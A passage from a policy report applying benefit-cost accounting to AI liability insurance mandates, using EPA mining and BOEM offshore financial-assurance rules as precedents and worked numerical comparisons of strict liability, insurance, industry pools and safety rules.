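| Lost value when development slows | Part cost, part transfer | Customers lose services, but some sales only move to a rival |
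| Unpriced government backstop | Transfer, with some added cost | Taxpayers take on losses, and taxes do economic damage of their own |

If a mandate makes developers compete for the few people who can test models for biological misuse, those people's salaries rise. The higher pay for work they were already doing is a transfer, and the cost is any extra work they do. Litigation counts only as a change from the baseline, and it could increase because a developer with $1 billion of cover is more worth suing.

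### Splitting a premium

Suppose a developer with $130 billion in assets pays $60 million a year for $1 billion of cover, the low end of Trout's price range. In the worked case, about $4 million of the premium covers expected claims and is a transfer. Suppose another $10 million pays for inspections, brokers and administration, which are costs. The remaining $46 million goes to the investors who would lose up to $1 billion after a catastrophe.

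That $46 million is the hardest item to classify. The insurer keeps the investors' $1 billion in bonds that go on earning interest, so it is not used up. Part of the $46 million covers tax, and part may be profit that the insurer can charge because it has few competitors. Both are transfers. There is a real cost if the $1 billion would otherwise have financed something more productive. The rest of the $46 million pays investors for bearing risk, which an analyst would leave out under Circular A-4's usual assumption of risk neutrality. An analyst who does count it should also count the benefit to victims of bearing less risk.

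The real cost of the cover is therefore between $10 million and $56 million a year. If only the expected-claims part of the premium responds to care, the mandate saves society $26 million a year before insurance costs. Its net benefit is then $16 million a year at the low cost and −$30 million at the high cost. Whether the net benefit is positive depends on how a single item is classified, so an analyst should publish both results.

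### Slower development and government backing

A mandate might push one developer out of the market and let the others raise prices. If they charge 1% more on $50 billion of sales, customers pay an extra $500 million, which Circular A-4 treats as a transfer from buyers to sellers. The cost is the value of the AI services that people no longer buy.

The cost of a delay is easier to estimate. If a mandate postpones a stream of benefits worth $10 billion by one year, the loss is $291 million at a 3% discount rate and $654 million at 7%. A rival's model may meet much of the same demand in the meantime, which would reduce the loss. When a developer cancels a dangerous model, the analyst should count the lost services as a cost and the avoided harm as a benefit, even if the services were worth far less than the harm.

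An analyst can overlook a government backstop because nobody pays for it until an accident happens. Under the terrorism-style backstop, the government would pay $1,504 million of a $2 billion claim. At a yearly risk of 0.385%, the expected payment is $5.8 million a year for each developer, or $29 million for five. The analyst should report this as a transfer from taxpayers, even if the government never pays a claim. In Circular A-94, OMB puts the economic damage from taxation at 25 cents per dollar raised, which would add a real cost of about $7 million a year. The estimate of harm should include any extra accidents that happen because insurers have less at stake.

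The cap on nuclear liability is a similar unpriced benefit, and estimates of its value vary enormously. An insurance mandate can also shrink a government backstop. If the government would otherwise have paid for part of a catastrophe, private insurance moves that expense from taxpayers to the developer's shareholders and customers.

### Why compensation adds nothing to net benefits

Suppose an AI-assisted attack destroys a house worth $300,000. If the developer pays the owner $300,000, the payment shifts the loss from the owner to the developer, but society has still lost the house. If analysts counted compensation as a benefit, a policy could look better when more accidents led to payments.

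Some consequences of compensation are real benefits, though. Quick payment may let victims get medical treatment they could not otherwise afford, and may keep a sound business from closing. An analyst can count these effects if there is evidence for them.

People also value protection from ruin. A household with $500,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $400,000 has an expected loss of $400. Assuming logarithmic utility, a common way to model how an extra dollar matters less to richer people, the household would pay about $800 to remove the risk. Guaranteed compensation is therefore worth about $400 more to it than under risk-neutral accounting.

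Circular A-4 asks for a separate account of who gains and who loses, with numbers where possible. The summary table that accompanies an analysis has lines for transfers, showing who pays and who receives. The withdrawn 2023 text let agencies give more weight to gains by poorer people. The 2003 text contains no such weights, so an analyst has to describe the distribution and leave the judgment to the decision-maker. Executive Order 12866 includes distribution and equity among the advantages an agency may consider when choosing between options. An agency could therefore prefer a policy with lower measured net benefits because it treats victims more fairly, if the agency explained the choice and the statute allowed it.

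In the worked case, the fairness argument for a $1 billion mandate is weak. If a developer with $130 billion causes a $1,000 billion catastrophe, the mandate raises victims' recovery from 13.0% to 13.1% of their losses. The industry pool raises this to 13.9% because the other four developers add $8 billion. The responsible developer's own $2 billion payment would have gone to victims anyway. A mandate might do much more for the victims of a smaller developer, or of a $5 billion accident.

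### What courts award and what society loses

An analyst needs two measures of harm: the damages a developer expects to pay, which help predict how it will behave, and the loss to society, which determines what preventing the accident is worth. Courts often award less than the social loss because some victims cannot prove their case and the law excludes some kinds of harm, but they can also award more. For example, if an oil spill costs a beach hotel $1 million in bookings and hotels inland gain $600,000 of that business, the spiller may owe $1 million for a net loss of at most $400,000.

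The gap is probably largest for deaths. Agencies value preventing a death by what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's guidance uses that figure, called the value of a statistical life, for analyses in 2024 prices. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which is about $11.5 million after inflation.

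Valued at $13.7 million each, one million deaths amount to a loss of $13.7 trillion. That is 65 times the roughly $210 billion Anthropic could draw on after its share sale, nine times the value of all its shares at the offering price, and more than 12 times the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers. No plausible increase in required insurance would close the gap. The total is less certain than its precision suggests, because the value per death is inferred from people's choices about tiny risks to themselves. It also leaves out injuries and the effect of a million sudden deaths on the economy.

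Court damages for a death mostly compensate the family for lost income and companionship, so they depend on what the victim earned, not on the value of a statistical life. The fund Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 followed a similar approach and paid about $2 million per death on average, or around $3.5 million in today's money. At that rate, a million deaths would produce awards of $3.5 trillion, about a quarter of the social loss.

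This weakens deterrence even for a developer that can pay. The $1,000 billion harm in the worked case equals about 73,000 deaths with no other damage. At $3.5 million per death, courts would award $256 billion. A developer with $500 billion could pay all of it, but it would spend $0.82 billion a year on care instead of $1.15 billion, and the yearly risk would be 0.20% instead of 0.10%. Requiring that developer to buy insurance would not help victims collect more, since it can already pay the full award. Higher damages or a safety rule would address the problem more directly.

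### How EPA handled mining guarantees

The most useful model for an AI analysis is EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis of Financial Responsibility Requirements under CERCLA § 108(b)* (2016). CERCLA, or Superfund, is the federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites. In January 2017, EPA proposed requiring companies that mine or process metals and certain other minerals to prove they could pay for future cleanups. It estimated that the 221 facilities it identified would need about $7.1 billion of coverage. Its preferred option required every company to use a trust fund, insurance, a letter of credit or a surety bond. The alternative let financially strong companies rely on their own assets.

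| Effect, at a 7% discount rate | Outside cover for everyone | Strong companies may self-insure |
|---|---|---|
| Cover from third parties | $7.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Yearly cost to mining companies | $171 million | $111 million |
| Part counted as a transfer to the financial industry | $127 million | $81 million |
| Part counted as a social cost | $44 million | $30 million |
| Cleanup costs shifted off the government, in total | $527 million | $511 million |

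EPA counted fees, commissions and paperwork as social costs and treated the cost of obtaining capital as a transfer. This treatment matches the low end of the cost range in the $60 million premium example. It probably understates the true cost a little, since some of the capital might have financed better projects. But EPA was right to exclude the $527 million from the benefits, because the same cleanups happen whether taxpayers or mining companies pay for them.

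The $527 million is a high estimate. EPA assumed, based on how often mining companies close, that 7.5% of the obligations would fall on the government without the rule. It also assumed that companies that closed would pay for none of their cleanup and that insurers and banks would never default.

EPA's preferred option, which did not let financially strong companies self-insure, cost an extra $14 million a year and protected the government from another $16 million over the whole 35-year period. On those figures, the option is hard to defend unless outside insurers would make strong companies noticeably safer. An analyst would face the same question about requiring Google or Anthropic to buy outside cover.

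EPA could not answer that question because it put no dollar values on the benefits it listed (better environmental performance, faster cleanups and clearer information for investors) or on the mining companies' spending on prevention, which it listed as a cost. Power (2017), in *The Economic Rationality of EPA's Proposed Financial Responsibility Requirements under CERCLA 108(b)*, objected that the agency had concentrated on comparing costs. The objection is fair, and a break-even calculation would have helped. If the $7.1 billion of cleanups were real and fell evenly over 35 years, they would cost about $200 million a year. The preferred option would have to prevent about 22% of that to cover its $44 million social cost, before counting the cost of prevention itself. The studies of Texas bonds and Michigan fuel tanks found effects of about that size, so the rule might have come close to breaking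 even.

EPA's administrator signed the decision to drop the proposal on 1 December 2017 (*Final Action*, 2017). The agency published it the following February (EPA, 2018), and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2019. EPA cited obstacles including disruption of state mining programmes, the difficulty of setting the right amounts, the cost, and doubts about whether companies could obtain the cover. It also changed its view of the baseline, concluding that modern mining practices and existing regulation had already reduced the risk. With so little baseline risk, reclassifying premiums would not have justified the rule.

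### How the Interior Department counted the same premiums twice, in opposite directions

Companies that drill offshore must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. If they go bankrupt first, taxpayers may have to pay. The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) tightened its financial assurance rules in 2024 and proposed loosening them in 2026.

BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024) required about $6.9 billion of new cover. The bureau reported the extra premiums, $559 million a year at a 7% discount rate, as compliance costs in its summary of the rule. It said the rule would meaningfully reduce the risk to taxpayers, but its headline table put a dollar figure only on the premiums, so the table shows a large cost and no measured benefit.

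BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), a proposal with the same title as the 2024 rule, estimates that the rule, fully applied, would require $7.0 billion of cover at a cost of $567 million a year. The proposal would remove $6.2 billion of that cover and save companies $508 million a year in premiums. BOEM counts the full amount as savings. If only 26% of a premium were a real cost, as in EPA's mining analysis, the saving to society would be about $130 million a year. This comparison is rough because the two agencies studied different instruments, but it shows how much the estimated saving depends on the share of premiums counted as a real cost.

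BOEM estimated the added risk for only one of its three main changes, which lets companies with somewhat lower credit ratings avoid posting cover. These companies have $327 million in obligations. The bureau multiplied each group's obligations by its yearly default rate, from 0.27% to 0.87%, and got an expected loss of $1.6 million a year. It compared this with $13.7 million in saved premiums and called the premiums an unjustifiable burden. The expected loss is a transfer because it would move from bond companies to taxpayers, and at least $1.6 million of the premium saving is therefore a transfer too.

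The biggest change would let a company avoid posting cover if a financially strong previous owner of the lease remained liable. This alone would save $484 million a year in premiums. BOEM says the change adds only minimal risk for taxpayers and compares the previous owners to bond companies. The comparison is fair, but bond companies charge for taking the risk. If a previous owner takes the same risk without charging, much of the saving is a transfer from that owner. The change could also help by making companies more careful about whom they sell old wells to.

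In comments on the proposal, Elmer Danenberger (2026), a former chief of the federal offshore regulatory programme, says he wants the government to settle how previous owners' liability works before it relaxes the requirements. He also asks for more certainty about these obligations when a lease changes hands. If courts later limited previous owners' liability, taxpayers would bear a risk that BOEM had valued at almost nothing.

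The third change would base the required amount on a cleanup estimate with a 50% chance of covering the full cost, down from 70%. On its own, this change would save $175 million a year in premiums. BOEM did not quantify the larger shortfalls that might follow or the extra drilling it expects from freeing up capital. It promised to work on estimating the change in risk for the final rule, which it had apparently not issued by early December 2026.

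### How to catch the common errors

A reviewer can find most accounting errors by tracing each dollar to the person who ends up with it. If an analysis of the $60 million premium lists $64 million in costs, the extra $4 million is the victims' expected damages, which the premium already included.

Avoided harm can also be counted twice. Suppose better testing halves a developer's risk and its premium falls. The lives saved are a benefit. To the extent that the premium fell because claims became less likely, the reduction reflects the same avoided accidents and is not a second benefit. A benefits table that lists both "lives saved" and "lower liability costs" is probably double-counting. A reduction in legal work or inspections would be a separate saving, but the analyst would have to show that fewer people were doing that work.

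An analyst can check whether a cost estimate counts the whole premium as a cost by dividing the yearly cost by the amount of cover. For BOEM's baseline, $567 million divided by $7.0 billion is 8.1%. If that matches the rate insurers or bond companies charge, the estimate still includes the transfers.

A reviewer can spot a missing backstop by adding up who pays after an accident. In the worked case of a $1,000 billion loss, with $2 billion of cover and the terrorism-style backstop, the developer pays $130 billion, the insurer $0.5 billion and the government $1.5 billion. The other $868 billion falls on victims or on taxpayers through later relief. An analysis that includes only the $130.5 billion paid by the developer and insurer omits both the promised government money and the much larger uncompensated loss.

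Reviewers should also check the arithmetic. In the 2026 proposal, BOEM gives the yearly saving at a 7% discount rate as $487 million in a table and $498 million in the text. Spreading the $5.16 billion total over 20 years at that rate gives $487 million.

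## Working through a comparison with numbers

Once an analyst has separated real costs from transfers, the last step is to score the options side by side. This example uses the developer from the worked case, which has $130 billion that courts could take, and the same $1,000 billion catastrophe, with a yearly risk of 1% if the developer takes no care. The care function is invented, so the scores are illustrative and useful mainly for finding out which assumptions determine the result.

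The baseline assumes that courts would hold the developer liable half the time, so the developer behaves as though it had $65 billion at stake. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

| Option | Care | Yearly risk | Care plus expected harm | Cost of running the policy | Net benefit over current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law, liability half the time | 0.13 | 0.77% | 7.82 | – | – |
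| Certain strict liability | 0.48 | 0.38% | 4.32 | About 0 | 3.50 |
| Strict liability plus $20 billion of cover, priced on observed care | 0.55 | 0.33% | 3.88 | 0.31–1.93 | 2.01–3.63 |
| The same cover at a fixed premium | 0.48 | 0.38% | 4.32 | 0.31–1.92 | 1.58–3.19 |
| Strict liability plus a pool whose members police each other | 0.72 | 0.24% | 3.10 | 0.10 | 4.62 |
| Safety rule that requires ideal care | 1.50 | 0.05% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 5.73 |

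The $0.10 billion for inspections under the pool and the rule is a guess. Litigation adds little to expected costs because it follows only an accident. If lawsuits after a catastrophe took $13 billion of lawyers' and experts' time, the expected cost under strict liability would be $0.05 billion a year.

The safety rule does best partly because the table assumes that the regulator knows the ideal level of care and that the developer complies. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of strict liability, because current law is mostly negligence, which can induce more care from a judgment-proof developer. Suppose courts demanded $0.6 billion of care a year. The developer would comply, because ignoring them would cost it $0.63 billion a year in limited care and expected damages, even with only a 50% chance of being held liable. Care plus expected harm would then be $3.61 billion, and switching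 to strict liability, with liability certain, would make society $0.71 billion a year worse off. If courts demanded $0.95 billion, the developer would comply only if it thought the chance of liability was at least 95%.

### Whether $20 billion of cover is worth its price

At an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, $20 billion of cover costs $1.2–2.0 billion a year. Only about $0.07 billion of that covers expected claims, and the rest is premium loading. The cover lowers the combined cost of care and expected harm by $0.44 billion, so whether it has a net benefit depends on how much of the loading is a real resource cost rather than a transfer.

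| Part of the premium counted as a real cost | Net benefit at 6% ($ billion a year) | Net benefit at 10% ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the loading | −0.69 | −1.49 |
| 26% of the premium, as in EPA's mining analysis | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| None | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The cover breaks even if real costs make up 39% of the loading at the lower price or 23% at the higher one.

The price is also extrapolated well beyond the policies it was quoted for. Insurers quoted it to Trout for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and $20 billion is 40 times the amount above which Trout expects supply to fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only with industry-wide coordination. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic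 incident could exceed insurers' capacity. A larger policy might cost more per dollar of cover because one customer would put so much capital at risk. It might also cost less because fixed expenses would be spread over more cover. A $10 million inspection, for example, is 1% of a $1 billion limit but only 0.05% of a $20 billion one. The $1 billion mandate specified earlier is more realistic, but it saves only $26 million a year before costs, which is too little to affect the ranking.

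The $0.44 billion saving assumes that when the developer becomes safer, its premium falls by exactly the reduction in expected claims. The premium could fall further, because making accidents less likely or smaller can also reduce the capital that cover requires. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* emphasises this kind of technical loss control partly for that reason. Even if the whole loading were a real cost, the cover would pay for itself if the premium fell by about $3.60 for every $1 fall in expected claims at the 6% price, or by about $12 at the 10% price.

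An insurer that charges a fixed premium can still affect care by requiring safeguards as a condition of coverage. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. In the worked case, a condition that raised spending on care to $0.95 billion a year would save $1.88 billion, more than four times the saving from basing premiums on observed care. The insurer would need to choose useful safeguards, but would then only have to verify that they were in place.

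A fixed premium for each model could also stop some releases. With $130 billion at stake, releasing a model costs the developer $0.98 billion a year in care and expected losses, and costs society as a whole $4.32 billion. The developer would release a model that earned it $1.5 billion a year, but would drop it if an insurer charged an extra $1.2 billion for that model. Society would then gain $2.8 billion a year if nobody else valued the model, but lose $3.2 billion if customers would have gained another $6 billion from it. This effect disappears if the developer pays the same premium however many models it releases.

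### The pool, and a poorer developer

For the same payment per company, a pool can put more money at stake than insurance does. The pool in the table has five members, each promising to pay up to $20 billion after any member's accident. An accident at one developer therefore costs the group $210 billion, with $130 billion from that developer and $80 billion from the other four. If the members can observe and correct each other's level of care, they will choose the level that suits a single company with $210 billion to lose.

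Because members pay only after an accident, the pool avoids most of the premium loading. But without mutual inspection, the combined cost of care and expected harm stays at $4.32 billion. With the $2 billion payments specified earlier, even perfect mutual inspection would save only $0.19 billion a year through the pool.

The results for a developer with $20 billion depend heavily on the care function. The next table includes the alternative function from the deterrence section, under which the first dollars spent on care are extremely effective.

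| Option for a $20 billion developer | Care plus expected harm, main function ($ billion a year) | Alternative function |
|---|---|---|
| Certain strict liability | 10.00 | 5.70 |
| Strict liability plus $20 billion of cover, priced on observed care | 10.00 | 4.34 |
| Strict liability plus the $20 billion pool, with four richer members | 5.35 | 2.83 |
| Safety rule requiring $1.50 billion of care | 2.00 | 1.71 |

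Under the main function, the cover saves nothing because exposure stays below the $50 billion threshold. Under the alternative function, it saves $1.37 billion a year, enough to offset the whole loading at the 6% price but not at the 10% price. The pool does better under both functions because the four other members have $80 billion at stake, which gives them a reason to monitor the weakest member.

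The rule would cost this developer 7.5% of its assets every year and might drive it out of business. Under the main function, the developer's activity costs society $2.00 billion a year even with ideal care, so society would be better off without its services if they are worth less than that.

### When the regulator sets the wrong standard

A regulator has a surprisingly wide margin for error in the worked case.

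| Required care ($ billion a year) | Care plus expected harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.18 |
| 1.00 | 2.35 |
| 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 3.00 | 3.02 |
| 4.50 | 4.50 |

Ignoring enforcement costs, any standard between $0.48 billion and $4.32 billion is better than strict liability for the $130 billion developer. Setting the standard $0.5 billion too high wastes less than $0.2 billion, because the extra care still prevents some harm.

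Requiring the wrong precautions is a more serious mistake. If only a quarter of the $1.50 billion goes on tests that reduce risk, care plus expected harm comes to $6.22 billion, compared with $4.32 billion under strict liability. The rule has a lower total than strict liability only if at least 42% of the spending reduces risk. A regulator that reused last year's tests on a new kind of model could easily fall short of that.

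Delay can also offset the rule's advantage over strict liability, which is $2.23 billion a year after inspection costs. Suppose the new models the developer produces each year are worth $100 billion to everyone who benefits from them, and testing delays their release by three months. The annual loss is $0.74 billion at a 3% discount rate and $1.68 billion at 7%.

### The break-even calculation

To break even, a policy that costs $0.5 billion a year must cut the yearly risk of a $1,000 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, since 0.0005 × $1,000 billion is $0.5 billion. This reduction is 13% of the 0.38% risk under strict liability.

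The $20 billion policy priced on observed care lowers the risk by 0.051 points. If its real cost were $0.5 billion before counting the extra $0.07 billion the developer spends on care, the required cut would be 0.057 points and the policy would fail. Leaving out the spending on care would make the policy seem to pass, which is an easy mistake when one part of an agency estimates premiums and another estimates safety spending.

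A cut of 20–25%, as in the Texas and Michigan studies, would be worth $0.77–0.96 billion a year. That would more than cover a policy cost of $0.5 billion, but not the $1.13 billion loading on the $20 billion policy at the 6% price.

For a $100 billion disaster, a policy would have to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points to justify the same $0.5 billion cost, which is impossible because the starting risk is only 0.38%.

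### Which assumptions change the ranking

The next table varies one input at a time. It includes $0.31 billion a year for administering the insurance and $0.10 billion for enforcing the rule. The regulator keeps the standard at $1.50 billion throughout, while the developer knows the true risk and adjusts its care accordingly.

| What changes | Current law | Strict liability | Strict liability plus cover | Safety rule |
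|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.82 | 4.32 | 4.19 | 2.10 |
| Risk without care is 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Risk without care is 10% | 8.97 | 5.48 | 5.34 | 6.58 |
| Harm is $100 billion | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| Harm is $10,000 billion | 77.05 | 38.94 | 34.19 | 6.58 |
| Care is half as effective | 10.00 | 7.95 | 7.38 | 3.83 |
| Alternative care function | 3.48 | 2.50 | 2.64 | 1.81 |

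The ranking of liability and the rule is most sensitive to the probability of harm. If the risk is a tenth of the regulator's estimate, the rule is the worst option because it forces the developer to spend money on care that prevents little harm. If the risk is ten times the estimate, strict liability leads the developer to spend $1.63 billion, more than the rule requires, so liability again ranks above the rule.

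At the higher risk, liability has the lower total cost only if the developer recognises that risk. If its managers still believed the risk was 1%, they would spend $0.48 billion on care and the total cost would be $38.94 billion, nearly six times the total under the rule. The choice between liability and regulation therefore depends largely on whether the developer or the regulator has the better estimate of the risk.

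The ranking also depends on the size of the harm. A developer worth $130 billion can pay for a $100 billion accident, so strict liability already gives it the right incentive, and both the cover and the rule waste money. For very large harms, the rule ranks far ahead, and the cover also easily passes the benefit-cost test. Even if the whole loading were a real cost, the cover would be worth buying for harms above about $2,350 billion at the 6% price, or $3,910 billion at the 10% price.

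The ranking does not change if care is half as effective. The shape of the care function matters more for insurance, because under the alternative function the coverage saves only $0.16 billion, which is less than it costs.

Some published risk figures are far higher than those in the table. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between three companies using scenario inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% over 18 months, equivalent to about 60% a year. The 18-month chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are illustrative judgments, and the paper also tries 25% in place of 75%. If the main-scenario figures were right, the cap would be worth $350 billion for a $1,000 billion catastrophe, and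 every cost in these tables would be negligible by comparison.

Premiums for five developers, each with $20 billion of coverage, would total $6–10 billion a year, far above OMB's threshold for a formal analysis of uncertainty. If the analyst gave equal weight to risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, strict liability would average about $3.6 billion a year, with or without coverage, and the safety rule $3.4 billion. This gap is so small that it gives little reason to prefer either, and slightly different weights would reverse it.

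### Where severity estimates could come from

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government make insurers estimate losses from hypothetical AI disasters. The proposal copies an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail, and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017.

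In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a fuel-laden cargo plane and explode it over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the crash coordinates and the types of building affected so each insurer can check which of its policies would pay. In another modelled scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

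An AI version would give analysts severity figures with a traceable origin, in place of a round number like $1,000 billion. But the terrorism exercise asks what a given event would cost, and a Circular A-4 analysis also needs to know how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, fill that gap with a repeated procedure:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the resulting losses.
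3. The underwriters also update their estimates in light of real events.
4. The agency combines and publishes the results, then writes another scenario.

They recommend keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters and working on several kinds of risk at the same time. The scenarios should also show where someone could have prevented the disaster, which would help an analyst estimate the effect of taking care.

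In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 riders. If a tenth of the riders died, the loss would be $6.9 billion, at $13.7 million per death. If all of them died, it would be $68.5 billion, about 7% of the $1,000 billion harm in the worked case. To defend that larger figure, an analyst needs a scenario in which the harm spreads, such as an epidemic or a long failure of the power grid.

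Insurers' answers would also need converting to total losses, because insured losses can be a small part of the total. Trout collects estimates for a catastrophic cyberattack on the United States that run from $23.8 billion in insured losses to $1,100 billion in economic damage over five years. Trout thinks the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten once such differences in definition are removed. Changing the harm by a factor of ten is still enough to reverse the ranking in the sensitivity table.

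Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread across countries and be far larger than a terrorist attack in one place, but reply that a trial would be cheap because the terrorism exercise costs only $4–7 million a year. If the true harm is $100 billion, a rule designed for $1,000 billion costs $0.80 billion a year more per developer than strict liability. A 1% chance of preventing that mistake for one developer would therefore be worth $8 million a year, which is more than the terrorism exercise costs.

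They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. Insurers would have to estimate probabilities to do this, and the terrorism exercise doesn't require them to. A list of enormous losses without probabilities could just as easily frighten people.

### Combining liability, insurance and a safety rule

In the main case, a developer that already spends the required $1.50 billion has no reason to spend more under strict liability, so adding liability to the rule saves nothing. The savings credited to each policy therefore depend on which one the analyst adds first. If strict liability comes first, it saves $3.50 billion and the rule saves another $2.23 billion. If the rule comes first, the rule saves all $5.73 billion. For this reason, an analyst should score the combination as a separate alternative.

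The two policies complement each other when the regulator doesn't know the risk. With equal weights on the three probabilities, the combination averages $3.1 billion a year, less than either policy alone. The rule keeps the developer careful when it has too little to lose, and liability makes the developer take more care than the rule requires when the risk turns out to be higher.

They also complement each other when inspectors can see only some of the risk. Suppose a pre-release test can catch half the risk, such as a model that explains how to make a pathogen. The other half depends on things only the developer can observe, such as how staff handle early warnings. The rule requires ideal care for the first half but cannot cover the second.

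| Policy | Total after costs ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| Current law | 7.82 |
| Safety rule alone | 5.01 |
| Strict liability alone | 4.32 |
| Strict liability plus $20 billion of cover | 4.19 |
| Strict liability plus safety rule | 3.26 |
| All three | 3.35 |

Strict liability and the rule together save over $1 billion a year compared with either alone. Adding insurance is no longer worthwhile, even at the low cost of $0.31 billion, because the rule has already removed half the risk, which reduces the saving from insurance from $0.44 billion to $0.22 billion. Insurance could still be worthwhile if the insurer had better access to the developer than the regulator did, or if its inspectors discovered safeguards that the regulator could later require of everyone. Trout gives the example of the airbag, which insurers promoted and then lobbied the government to mandate, but concedes that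 effective private oversight might stop the government from building its own expertise.

Liability could make the insurer's inspections more useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that strict liability for certain catastrophes would focus insurers on the technology, since they would gain less from legal manoeuvres. Lawsuits alone produce little information about safety because, as Dattani and his co-authors point out, most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

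The benefits of combining the policies disappear if obeying the rule protects a developer from lawsuits, as some state bills would allow. In the split-risk example, complete protection would leave the developer with no financial reason to reduce the half of the risk that inspectors cannot see. The total would rise from $3.26 billion to $6.10 billion a year, which is higher than under strict liability with no safety rule.
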